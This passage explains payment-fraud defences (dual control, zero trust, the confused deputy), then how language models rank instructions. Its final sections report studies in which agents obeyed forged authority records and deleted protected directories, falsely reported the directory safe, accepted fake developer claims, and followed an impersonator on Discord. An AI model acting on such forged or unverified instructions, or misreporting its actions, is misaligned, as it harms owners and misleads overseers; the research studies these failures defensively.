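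Checks also take staff time. Westbrook and colleagues timed the average double-check at 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving mandatory independent checks for higher-risk situations and providing the staff to do them. A company could likewise require separate evidence for new bank accounts and unusually large payments, and use a lighter check for the monthly electricity bill.

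### Two people, one faulty instrument

Approvers may also trust the same machine. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes experiments in which people monitored simulated flights with an automated aid. The aid occasionally missed an event or recommended the wrong action. The participants knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map on their screens were always right.

In one experiment, 40 students worked with the aid and 40 without it. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, and students without it missed an average of 0.18. The aid improved performance overall, but the students who had it stopped watching for the events it was supposed to announce.

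In a further experiment, Skitka's team tested whether a second person would help by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 crews of two. Both students in a crew were responsible for monitoring, but only the "pilot" pressed the buttons, and the "co-pilot" also had multiplication problems to solve. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either figure.

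Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the display had no effect, nor did training that told participants they must verify every instruction. Training that explained these errors reduced the number of wrong instructions participants followed, from 3.84 under ordinary training to 2.59, but not the number of events they missed. Skitka and colleagues later published the crew experiment as *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

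The participants were students with little at stake, and the co-pilots were busy, so the result may not carry over exactly to a finance department. Busy approvers are common, though, and two who rely on the same payment software or the same AI agent's summary could easily have a high *b*.

### Can another checker make things worse?

A second person may also make the first less careful. Skitka cites an earlier study in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when trying to spot brief flashes on a screen.

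The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this worry to nuclear security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he argued that more guards could produce less security. An extra guard might be working for the terrorists, guards might shirk because they expect their colleagues to stay alert, and managers who feel safer might take more risks.

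In his reply *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), the nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn gives the numbers in Sagan's model of shirking. One guard alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, two guards together are 84% effective, and three are slightly less effective than two. With six guards, each guard's effectiveness falls to zero, and so does the force's.

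Bunn pointed out that the result depends heavily on the subtraction. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, total effectiveness climbs to about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there through all the force sizes Bunn plotted. No public data showed which curve is right, and Bunn suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already stage. He also argued that a larger force can make guards more willing to fight and provides enough people that no guard has to be alone at a critical post. A later simulation, Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires*, supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation cannot supply the missing data.

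The same reasoning gives a rough test for payment approvers. Suppose an approver working alone passes 10% of forged orders, and that *b* is 20% once there are two. Each approver would then have to pass about 27% before the pair let through more forged orders than one person working alone. Few approvers are likely to become that much more careless, so a second approver probably helps in most offices. The benefit may still be much smaller than managers expect, especially if they drop the callback because two people now sign.

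### Bybit: several signers, one false display

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people to sign each transaction. Several people signed this one, believing it was a routine transfer between the company's own wallets.

The thieves had tampered with the software that showed the signers what they were approving. It displayed the routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. Every signature was genuine, and the system counted them correctly. The thieves did not need to steal any signer's key or persuade each signer separately.

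For this attack, *b* was close to 100%, because one false display could mislead everyone who relied on it. Another signer using the same display would have helped little. Bybit needed at least one signer with a separate way to read the transaction, such as a device that decoded it independently and showed its effect in plain language. European payment rules protect the payer's display as well as the code because of the same danger.

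### Who bears the loss under US law

American law gives companies a financial reason to accept dual control when a bank offers it. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law enacted by US states, governs wire transfers between businesses and their banks. The bank normally bears the loss from a payment order that the customer did not authorize. But it can shift the loss to the customer if the two had agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith and in line with the customer's written instructions.

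A procedure can be commercially reasonable without being the best available. Courts consider the customer's wishes, the size, type and frequency of its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers generally use. The customer bears the loss if it turned down a reasonable procedure and agreed in writing to be bound by orders that passed a weaker one.

This happened to Choice Escrow and Land Title, a Missouri company that held money for people buying property. Judge Wollman (2014) describes the case in a federal appeals court ruling, *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank*. BancorpSouth offered its online customers dual control, under which a payment waited in a queue until a second user logged in and approved it. Choice declined dual control and signed a waiver, and it also declined a daily limit on transfers. Its remaining protections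 were passwords and software that checked whether the user was on a recognised computer.

In November 2009, Choice forwarded the bank a warning about phishing and asked whether it could block foreign transfers. The bank replied that it could not block only those and recommended dual control. Choice declined again, explaining that one employee was often alone in the office and that dual control would be difficult "unless we all shared pass words". Sharing passwords would have let one employee both enter and approve a transfer.

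A virus later infected an employee's computer. On March 17, 2010, a thief used the employee's password, imitated the computer and sent $440,000 to Cyprus.

The court held that Choice had to bear the loss. The employee Choice had described as often alone was not authorized to send payments, and the two authorized employees both worked full time. They did not have to act at the same time, since one could enter a payment in the morning and the other could approve it in the afternoon. Choice usually knew its property closing dates in advance, and it could have authorized more employees.

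Choice also argued that the bank should have had a person review each order for anything unusual. The stolen payment carried the note "invoice:equipment", which was odd for an escrow company. Wollman answered that a bank with 400,000 checking customers could not be expected to remember what each one did. The only role of BancorpSouth's employees was to route orders that had already passed the security checks, and Choice knew that. The appeals court also revived the bank's claim for its legal fees.

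Wollman's first argument for dual control resembles the calculation for independent approvers. Phishing succeeds with about one in every few thousand recipients, so two employees of the same company are unlikely to fall for the same scam. This may be too optimistic, because a thief who has broken into one employee's computer can write to the other as a trusted colleague. His second argument is stronger. Without the second user's login, the thief's order would have stayed in the queue, where staff could see a payment that none of them had entered.

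A customer has one other, narrow way to shift the loss back to the bank. The trial court's ruling, *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (W.D. Mo. 2013), quotes part of the relevant provision. Broadly, the customer must prove that the thief was not someone it had trusted with its payments, and did not get access or the information needed for the breach from a source it controlled. Whether the customer was at fault doesn't matter. This is very hard to prove if a computer in the customer's own office was infected.

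The 2022 amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code added biometrics to the listed methods for a security procedure. They also made clear that requiring an order to come from a known email address, IP address or telephone number is not by itself a security procedure. A bank in a state that has adopted the amendments therefore cannot shift a loss to its customer merely because the forged order came from a known email address.

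The clerk's company would have less protection than Choice sought. Article 4A puts the loss on the bank only for orders that the customer did not authorize. Choice's thief sent the order himself, but the clerk is an employee entitled to send payments, so the clerk's order would likely count as authorized even though a forged email prompted it. Dual control at the bank would bring in a second employee, who would see a payment that a colleague really had entered and an email, apparently from the finance director, explaining it.

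## Zero trust: checking every request instead of trusting position

Callbacks and second approvers protect particular payments, but a company also has to decide which people and programs can reach the payment system. For a long time, most companies decided this largely by location and trusted computers on the office network. Under zero trust, software checks each request for access and does not grant it merely because of where the request comes from or who owns the device.

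### The network as a credential

The older design is called the perimeter model. A company places a firewall, which filters traffic, between its own network and the internet, and concentrates its security work there. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) describes how this became standard in the 1990s. One attraction was that guarding a single boundary is easier than configuring thousands of machines securely. The weakness was already known in 1990, when Bill Cheswick, who had set up such a gateway at AT&T, called the result "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre". An intruder who got through the shell could move from machine to machine with few further checks.

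In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, a company using the perimeter model assumes that its internal network "speaks for" its staff, meaning that a request from the network can be treated as a request from them. A clerk may make the same assumption about the finance director's mailbox. Each assumption fails once an intruder gets into the network or mailbox concerned, and neither settles who may change a supplier's bank details.

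### From the Jericho Forum to BeyondCorp

In 2003, a group of senior security managers, mostly in the UK, founded the Jericho Forum to campaign against relying on the network perimeter. Their companies had to let partners and contractors in and let their own staff work elsewhere, and each exception made another hole in the firewall. Paul Simmonds, one of the founders, told Spencer and Pizio that AstraZeneca's firewall had about 2,500 undocumented rules in the 1990s, and that he did not know what they were. Ten years later, Dobson and Hietala (2013) announced on behalf of The Open Group, an industry standards body, that the Forum had accomplished its mission.

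The name "zero trust" comes from John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester. Kindervag (2010), in *No More Chewy Centers*, pointed out that firewalls came with one port labelled "trusted" and another labelled "untrusted", and argued that no network should be labelled trusted. His main example was Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. Cummings had access to the clients' passwords, so a firewall was little help against him. A crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report, and he set up a laptop that let his accomplices download reports automatically. The thefts involved about 30,000 people's identities and continued until 2002, two years after he had left the job.

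Google then rebuilt its own systems along these lines in its BeyondCorp project. Ward (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, explained that the company was abolishing its privileged internal network and moving its corporate applications to the internet, so that staff could work from any network without a VPN, an encrypted link into the office. A later paper by Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, also called *BeyondCorp*, describes access rules based on the device, its current state and its user. Google (2019) lists as a core principle that its systems authenticate, authorize and encrypt every request.

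### The seven tenets

Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, set out NIST's version of the design. In plainer words, their seven tenets are:

1. Treat every data source and computing service as a resource to protect.
2. Secure all communication, including traffic inside the company's own network.
3. Grant access to one resource for one session, with no more permission than the task needs.
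4. Decide by a policy that uses current information about the user, the device and the circumstances.
5. Monitor the condition of every device, and trust none of them inherently.
6. Authenticate and authorize before giving access, and keep re-evaluating afterwards.
7. Collect information about devices, traffic and requests, and use it to improve the policy.

Rose and colleagues describe these as ideals and accept that an organisation may not fully achieve all of them. The third is a little looser than the slogan "check every request", because it applies to sessions, and a login from "sometime recently" may be good enough. But permission to use one resource never automatically gives permission to use another.

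NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* compares the remaining risk to an airport, where security staff screen passengers at a checkpoint and everyone beyond it mingles in the boarding area with the same level of trust. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource, so the area behind it is small.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the clerk wants to open a supplier's record in the payment system. Rose and colleagues treat the clerk, the laptop and the application together as a single requester, which they call the subject.

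1. The clerk's laptop sends the request.
2. A gateway in front of the payment system, the *policy enforcement point*, receives the request and keeps the connection closed for now.
3. The gateway forwards the request to the *policy administrator*, which passes it to the *policy engine*.
4. The policy engine compares the request with the company's rules and with what it has on record about the clerk's account and the laptop. It then grants or refuses access and logs the decision.
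5. If the answer is yes, the policy administrator tells the gateway to open a connection and may issue a key that works only for this session.
6. While the clerk works, the gateway monitors the session. A time limit, a request for something new or unusual activity can trigger another login. If the clerk fails it, the policy administrator has the gateway close the connection.

Together these components do the job of the reference monitor in the older theory. They communicate over a separate control network that ordinary users and applications cannot reach directly. A thief who gets into a payment session therefore can't use it to send the policy engine new rules.

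### What the policy engine takes into account

The engine can use the clerk's identity and method of login, the permissions assigned to the account, the laptop's software and security updates, the time, the clerk's past behaviour and reports of current attacks. It can also use location, for example to refuse all requests from abroad. Under zero trust, however, neither an acceptable location nor a company-owned laptop is ever enough by itself. Network hardware addresses are poor evidence of which device sent a request because attackers can fake them.

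Rank alone doesn't grant access either. Rose and colleagues advise companies to assign permissions to individuals, not simply to anyone who seems to fit a role. A finance director without permission to edit supplier records can't edit them. Their listed inputs to an access decision don't include the requester's reasons, tone or deadline, so an eloquent email can't influence it.

A company can combine the inputs by requiring a request to meet every condition on a list, or by adding up points and setting a threshold. In an invented example, a company awards 40 points for a healthy company laptop, 40 for a fresh two-factor login, 10 for normal working hours and 10 for a familiar location, and requires 85 to change bank details. The clerk, at work on a Tuesday morning, scores 100. A thief who has the clerk's laptop and can complete the login, but tries at 3 a.m. from another city, scores 80 and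 must provide further proof. A thief with only the password and a different computer can score at most 20.

With a points system, strong evidence of one kind can make up for missing evidence of another. If the company lowered the threshold to 55, anyone could use the clerk's unlocked laptop at lunchtime without logging in again, because the laptop, hours and location add up to 60 points. A list of required conditions avoids this, but it also refuses the clerk who has a good reason to work from a hotel.

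The engine may also evaluate requests together. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If the same account suddenly opens more than 100, an engine that tracks its history can raise an alarm, while one that evaluates each request separately would miss the change.

### A request to change the supplier's bank details

How much this helps against the thief in the original example depends on what the thief controls:

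| What the thief has | Perimeter model | Zero trust |
|---|---|---|
| Control of some other computer in the office | The thief can often reach the payment system and look for a way in | The gateway keeps the connection closed |
| The clerk's password, on the thief's own computer | This may be enough once the thief is on the network | This is not enough if the policy requires the clerk's laptop and a second login factor |
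| The director's mailbox, and a clerk who believes the email | The clerk makes the change | The clerk makes the change |

In the bottom row, the clerk scores 100. The request comes from the right employee on the right laptop at the usual time, and the policy allows that employee to edit supplier records. The engine has authenticated the clerk, but nobody has authenticated the command the clerk is following, because it arrived by email instead of through the gateway.

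The company can improve on this by changing the policy so that the clerk's account can propose new bank details but not activate them. Activation could require a second employee's session and a logged callback to the supplier, and the software would make it hard to skip either step.

### Least privilege

Taking away the clerk's power to activate a change is an example of least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions its work requires. Least privilege is another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, and both Kindervag's model and NIST's include it.

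Every check is wrong sometimes, and least privilege limits the damage when that happens. Suppose thieves have a 2% chance of taking over the clerk's account in a given year. If the account lets them steal $5 million, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. If its permissions limit the theft to $50,000, the expected loss is $1,000. The company can lower a payment limit in an afternoon. Making the account a hundred times harder to steal would reduce the expected loss by the same amount, but it would be very hard to do.

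Least privilege also protects against people whose identity nobody doubts. Kindervag describes Cynthia Whitehead, who had access to former employees' records and to the payroll system at her company. She marked more than a dozen former employees as active, entered false records of their work, arranged their wages and collected about $300,000 over three years. If she had been allowed to do only some of these things, she would probably have needed an accomplice.

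Permissions are hard to keep up to date. People change jobs, leave, or cover for absent colleagues, and a manager who is tired of requests may approve far more access than anyone needs. The access Cummings had arranged lasted for two years after his job ended.

### Limits that NIST acknowledges

A thief who has stolen valid credentials, or a dishonest employee, can still do whatever the account permits. Rose and colleagues expect attackers to focus on the accounts with the most useful permissions, and note that a thief after money may value a payment account as highly as an administrator's. Monitoring for unusual behaviour helps only if the thief behaves unusually, and a $48,000 payment to a regular supplier during office hours does not stand out.

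The decision system is itself a target. An administrator who can edit the policy engine's rules can make unapproved changes, and an attacker who controls the policy administrator can open connections that the rules forbid. Rose and colleagues recommend logging and auditing every change to the configuration. The stored rules also need protection, because an intruder could read them to learn which accounts are worth stealing.

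If the policy engine or policy administrator stops working, nobody can open new connections, not even authorized users. Keeping backup copies in several places reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Rose and colleagues also warn about software that has its own permissions. An attacker who can interact with it may be able to trick it into doing something the attacker isn't allowed to do. They were writing about automated security tools, but programmers had encountered the problem decades earlier.

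### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive debugging output.

The compiler also kept statistics about its own use in a file called STAT in the system directory SYSX. Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory so that it could update STAT. The same directory held BILL, the company's billing records. A customer learned that file's name and entered it as the file for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

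The customer had permission to run the compiler, the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and nobody had forged anything. The customer did not have permission to write to BILL, but the system never checked that. The compiler had some authority from the customer and some from Tymshare, with no way to indicate which it was using, so Hardy called it a confused deputy.

The obvious repairs don't work well. If the compiler refused to write in other directories, it would block customers with good reasons to send output there. If it refused to write only in SYSX, it would block people with legitimate access to SYSX. If it refused to write only to BILL, other sensitive files would remain exposed, and the compiler would need an update whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. That would have protected BILL, because the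 compiler could have used the customer's authority to open the output file, and the attempt would have failed. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and some authority had nothing to do with files.

Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and gives permission to use it. Anyone can type the name BILL, but only someone with access to the file can hand over a capability for it. The compiler would write its statistics with its own capability for STAT, and its debugging output with whatever capability the customer supplied. *The Confused Deputy*, a University of Texas lecture on the same case, describes a version for modern operating systems. The program that launches the compiler first opens the output file, using its own limited permissions, then passes the compiler the open file instead of a name.

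The deceived clerk is a deputy of this kind. The company gives the clerk permission to change bank details, and the email supplies an account number, which anyone can type. Zero trust software confirms that the clerk has the permission but cannot detect on whose behalf the clerk is using it. Under Hardy's approach, whoever orders the change would have to provide the authority for it along with the account number. A thief with access to the director's mailbox then couldn't order the change, unless the director kept that authority in the mailbox.

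### Evidence on benefits and costs

Good evidence shows that organisations can build zero trust systems. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 working examples that NIST built with 24 collaborators, mostly technology vendors, using products already on the market. The guide explains how to build such systems but does not test whether organisations that use them suffer fewer breaches. The vendors also had an interest in showing that their products worked.

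Claims about savings also tend to come from interested parties, such as Forrester, which sells advice on zero trust. Its 2013 submission to NIST, *Developing a Framework to Improve Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity*, called zero trust "cost-effective" and easy to implement, and cited Forrester's own survey to show that insiders caused more breaches than outsiders. A later Forrester article, *A Look Back At Zero Trust*, conceded that many organisations find the approach too hard, slow or expensive, but maintained that it would bring them savings in the long run.

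Rose and colleagues are more open about the work involved. They expect the new system to wrongly refuse requests during a period of adjustment, and warn that asking people to log in again too often makes it hard to use.

Official reviews of zero trust in the United States mostly assess plans. The Defense Department inspector general's 2025 audit examined whether the department had produced the zero trust strategy and plans that Congress required. The same year, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 24 of the department's large business IT programs and found that four had no plan to adopt zero trust by the department's 2027 deadline. In December 2026, Bernstein reported a breach of the Air Force's cloud platform, Cloud One, in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust deadline*. Experts took the breach as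 a sign that no organisation ever fully achieves zero trust, because what it requires keeps changing. A single breach is weak evidence about how many breaches zero trust prevents.

Almost all of the 22 civilian agencies covered by GAO's *Cybersecurity* (November 2026) had fully developed zero-trust plans, but only five had addressed all the federal guidance that GAO selected. The headline of Bracken (2026), *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, overstates this finding, since an agency can address all the guidance in its plans and still have years of installation ahead. Bracken reports that thirteen agencies had fully documented how far zero trust had progressed on their most important systems, six had done so partly, and three had not documented it at all. Officials blamed limited staff and money, among other things. GAO's auditors replied that without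 this documentation, agency leaders may not be able to plan for the additional resources they need.

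## How language models decide whose instructions count

If an AI agent takes over the clerk's job, zero trust software can check the agent's permissions just as it checked the clerk's. But the agent must still decide whose orders to follow, as the clerk did.

### One sequence, several labels

The one long text that a language model reads is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software that runs the model, called the host, builds this sequence from separate messages and gives each message a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, uses five roles. In the clerk's job they might look like this:

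| Role | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI | A rule that OpenAI adds for one of its products |
| Developer | Whoever built the application | "Pay invoices that the finance director has approved" |
| User | The person using the application | A manager's request to process today's invoices |
| Assistant | The model | The model's earlier replies |
| Tool | A program that the model calls | The finance director's email, fetched from the mail server |

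The host sets each message's role, and neither the model nor a thief who can only send email can change it, so a role is a weak kind of authenticated channel. It is weak partly because it identifies a connection and not a person, so anyone who sits down at the manager's unlocked computer can write user messages. It also depends on careful programming. OpenAI lets developers send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that no model wrote. An application that pastes a supplier's email into a user message gives the supplier the user's role.

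A message does not gain authority by claiming it. If an attacker formats part of an email to look like a message from the developer, the host still delivers the whole email as tool output. One attack in *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for training models to rank instructions correctly, uses a made-up priority scale and assigns its own instructions the top number. The scale doesn't change how the host labels the message, so the attack works only if the model follows the scale.

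Models' internal activations reflect the real source labels. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of four open-weight models. The classifiers identified which of four source markers a passage carried with at least 97.5% accuracy, but their accuracy fell to chance when Leong removed the markers. They may have detected only formatting, and the result doesn't show that the models treat one source as more trustworthy than another or that the labels affect the models' behavior.

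### OpenAI's chain of command

To settle conflicts between messages, OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, from highest to lowest:

1. **Root**: rules in the Model Spec that nobody can override in a conversation.
2. **System**: rules that OpenAI can change through system messages, but developers and users can't.
3. **Developer**: instructions from whoever built the application.
4. **User**: instructions from the person using it.
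5. **Guideline**: defaults, such as a style of writing, that the context of a conversation can override.
6. **No authority**: assistant and tool messages, and any quoted text, images or attached files.

The model should collect every instruction that might apply and give each one the level of the message it came in. It should then drop any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that look like mistakes. Arguments in a message don't raise its level. OpenAI wants the model to ignore commands, moral appeals and clever reinterpretations in lower-level messages about how to apply higher-level rules.

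By default, the finance director's email has no authority, even if it is genuine. The model should treat the request to pay as information about what the email contains.

An agent that ignored every instruction in text without authority couldn't do much of the clerk's job, so OpenAI allows an instruction to delegate some of its authority to such text. In one example, a developer tells a customer service assistant to follow a customer's saved preferences on style but not on substance. The preferences ask for a particular closing phrase and any shipping discount the customer wants. The assistant should use the phrase and refuse the discount. This is the old formula "A controls *s*", with *s* limited to matters of style.

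Users also delegate without saying so. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature usually expects it to follow the instructions in the project's own files. OpenAI tells the model to use "context, common sense, and careful judgment" here. The model should ignore instructions unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction may be intended but could do serious harm, the model should ask the user. Otherwise it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently. It should also consider where the text came from. An instructions file in the project folder deserves more trust than a stray file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

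A company that wants its agent to pay invoices has to give it an instruction like "pay what the finance director approves". The director's email then matters again, but the ranking can't help the model decide whether the director wrote it, because a genuine email and a forged one arrive in the same role, at the same level, and may contain the same words.

When the origin of an instruction is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to ask the user before doing anything costly. In its example, a user tells the assistant to follow an internal wiki page that an attacker has altered, and the assistant stops when it reaches an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. That instruction is strange enough to stand out, but the payment requested in the clerk's email is routine and goes to a known supplier, so a model might notice only the new account number. Even if the model does ask, the manager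 who answers may have read the same forged email, a problem also faced by the approver in U.S. Bank's example who telephoned the deceived controller.

These rules come from the October 27, 2025 version. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced a later version in December, with new principles for users under 18. The chain of command was still central to the Spec in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The same article acknowledges that the company's models do not yet fully follow the Spec, which usually describes behaviour up to three months in the future. Training can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong answers elsewhere.

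### What training on priority achieves

Developers train models specifically to follow these rankings. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, from platform rules down to tool outputs, which makes ten pairs of levels that can conflict. When instructions from two levels conflict, the model must follow the one from the higher level. Otherwise, it must follow both.

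On small models, training makes a large but uneven difference. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) compares how well models follow a rule given alone with how well they follow it when other text conflicts with it. The scores on one of its tests, called language detection, were:

| Model | Rule alone | With a conflict | With a conflict, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95.8 | 4.5 | 70.7 |
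| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 0.6 | 15.2 |

Released models also differ in whose instructions they favour. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models system and user messages that disagreed about formatting, wording or style. Some models mostly followed the system message, some mostly followed the user, and for others it made no difference which message an instruction came from. Within Google's Gemma-4 family, the system message carried more weight in larger models. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but the researchers could predict from its internal activations which message it would follow. By adjusting those activations, they increased how often it followed the system message from 13% to 53%, though they tried this on only four conflicts. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) likewise finds that a model can internally give too much weight to the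 user's request, and so follow an unsafe request over the system message.

The largest models probably do better. OpenAI reports that its newer models follow the Spec more closely than its older ones, although a small part of the improvement comes from testing the older models against newer rules.

Before a model can rank an instruction, it has to recognise one, which can be hard. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that whether a message is an instruction or data depends on context. In its example, a system message forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, and the agent reads an email. Depending on the context, the same email may be only information, or it may amount to a request to share the details, which the model should refuse.

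A model that ranks every instruction perfectly could still pay a thief. Suppose a company tells the model to pay invoices the director has approved, and a thief emails an invoice with new bank details for a supplier, claiming that the director has approved it. The email doesn't conflict with the company's rule, so ranking the two wouldn't prevent the payment. The email would conflict if the company added a rule that no email may change a supplier's bank details. Training the model to prioritize instructions would then help it follow that rule.

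### A test the model sets and grades itself

A clerk who doubts a caller's identity might ask questions that only the right person could answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) examined what happens when a chat assistant tries this. They told five assistants that they were developers of the model, and all five rejected the bare claim. They then asked for ten questions that would distinguish a developer from an ordinary user, answered them, and asked for a verdict. They had prepared the answers from public information about each family of models and added detailed engineering explanations.

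Claude refused to write the test because it could not check the answers. ChatGPT wrote one but said that it measured knowledge, not identity, and returned "cannot verify". Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 returned "verified", and Qwen welcomed the supposed developer back. Llama 3.2 also accepted the claim and began describing the computer it was running on, getting some details wrong.

These assistants chose the questions, decided what a good answer would contain and graded the replies without an answer key. Mistral asked about an undisclosed dataset and private details of its deployment, but could not check the answers. Harder questions would not have fixed this. A clerk who asks the director about last week's meeting can check the reply because the clerk knows what happened there.

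The verdicts don't seem to have given the user any new access. Qwen and Mistral replied, when asked, that the label granted none, and Llama kept refusing requests for passwords and similar secrets. Abbas and Xu did not have Qwen or Mistral operate any tools, so the evidence for those two is limited to their replies about permissions. The study also tested only five assistants in one staged conversation, with answers that depended on the questions each model asked, so it can't show how often such failures happen.

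A false verdict could do more damage in an agent that keeps notes. If the software saves "user is a verified developer" to the agent's memory, a later step may treat it as fact. Abbas and Xu did not observe this, but they recommend that any record of a person's role include who issued it and when it expires, and that the model be unable to write or upgrade those fields.

### Forged notices and polite requests

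Leong ran much larger experiments on agents that read forged orders. In the October 20, 2026 version of the paper, Leong withdraws the main claims of an earlier version, including evidence that a model had recognised forged authority and obeyed it anyway. The scoring software had searched for words such as "fabricated", so it counted responses as recognising a forgery even when the model had found no sign of fabrication.

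In the main experiment, an agent manages files and has a tool for deleting them. Its memory contains a record stating that one project directory must be preserved, and a forged record that invokes some authority and orders a clean-up. Leong tried 50 wordings of the forged record, up to ten times each, on 29 endpoints, meaning models as reached through a particular online service. The deletion tool was simulated. The 14,294 valid trials came out as follows:

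| What the agent did | Trials |
|---|---|
| Tried to delete the protected directory by name | 164 |
| Tried to delete a folder containing it, or gave no folder name | 1,659 |
| Tried to delete something else | 1,028 |
| Did not use the deletion tool | 11,443 |

If only the first row counts as a failure, the average endpoint failed 1.21% of the time. Adding the second row raises the figure to 12.9%, and adding the third raises it to 20.2%. The 12.9% figure is probably closest to the harm a company would care about, because deleting a folder usually deletes everything inside it. None of the 50 forged records named a directory, so the agents had to choose one, and they mostly chose the folder above the protected one. A simulated tool can't confirm that the files would have been lost, however. Leong also chose this middle rule after collecting the data, but had fixed the strictest rule beforehand.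 That is normally a reason to prefer the strict rule, because a researcher who has seen the results can pick the rule that makes them most striking. Without a forged record, the middle rule gives a failure rate of about 0.1%.

The endpoints varied widely around the average. By the middle rule, eight never failed, while GPT-4.1-mini failed at least once on 46 of the 50 wordings. Leong chose endpoints based on availability, so the average and its margin of error (6.6% to 20.1%) do not describe AI agents in general. The agents' own reports were also an unreliable safeguard. Two AI judges read the reports from the trials in the second row and found that in 62% of those trials, the agent reported a deletion but also stated or implied that the protected directory was safe.

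A further experiment suggests that authority was only part of the problem. Ten endpoints received a request to delete files in a setting where nothing forbade it. One version was a forged record with conspicuous signs of authority. Another was a casual note from a colleague who claimed no authority and explained that the directory held old scratch files. All ten endpoints carried out the casual request, each in 71 to 150 of 150 trials. Six of them followed it more often than the forged record, which they followed in at most 40 trials. Two of those six were Claude models that never followed the forged record.

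Obeying the casual note was not necessarily a mistake, since it gave a reason and broke no rule. Leong interprets the result as a readiness to act on unverified text in memory. A model that has learned to distrust official-looking headers may still obey the kind of friendly note that BEC thieves already know how to write.

Claims of authority had more effect when a rule prohibited the requested action. In a test with three models, the system message allowed the agent only to read files, but a user asked for a deletion. A record claiming that permissions had been temporarily elevated led to deletion attempts in 53 of 150 trials, 50 of them by GPT-4.1-mini. An equally long explanation of why the deletion was useful led to no attempts.

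Telling the model to check for forgeries first can help, but the effect depends heavily on the instruction. With one instruction, GPT-4.1-mini flagged the forged record in 141 of 150 trials and deleted files in six. A longer instruction asked whether claims of authority looked authentic or fabricated, then told the model to proceed with the user's request. With that instruction, GPT-4.1-mini flagged nothing and deleted files in all 150 trials. Some models also raised false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed suspicion of a harmless maintenance note every time.

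A clear prohibition may be more useful. Leong gave 15 models a system message that forbade deletion, together with 50 new forged records, and the models attempted deletion in 132 of 7,500 trials (1.76%). GPT-4.1-mini made 120 of those attempts. The low rate can't be credited to the prohibition alone, because the forged records had also changed.

### Agents in real workplaces

Experiments with one forged record leave out much of what an agent deals with at work, such as several people talking to it at once over different channels. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of their own virtual computers. Each agent had an owner. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to make them misbehave.

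A researcher changed their Discord display name to that of the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel they had already been using, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash had no record of its earlier suspicions and accepted the researcher as its owner. Ash deleted its memory and settings files on the researcher's orders, and the researcher was able to change the agent's name and reassign administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services that lack a reliable ID.

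People could often get an agent to comply without impersonating its owner. Another researcher told Ash that time was running out and obtained a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents had no reliable way to represent whom they served and what they owed to everyone else. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or forceful.

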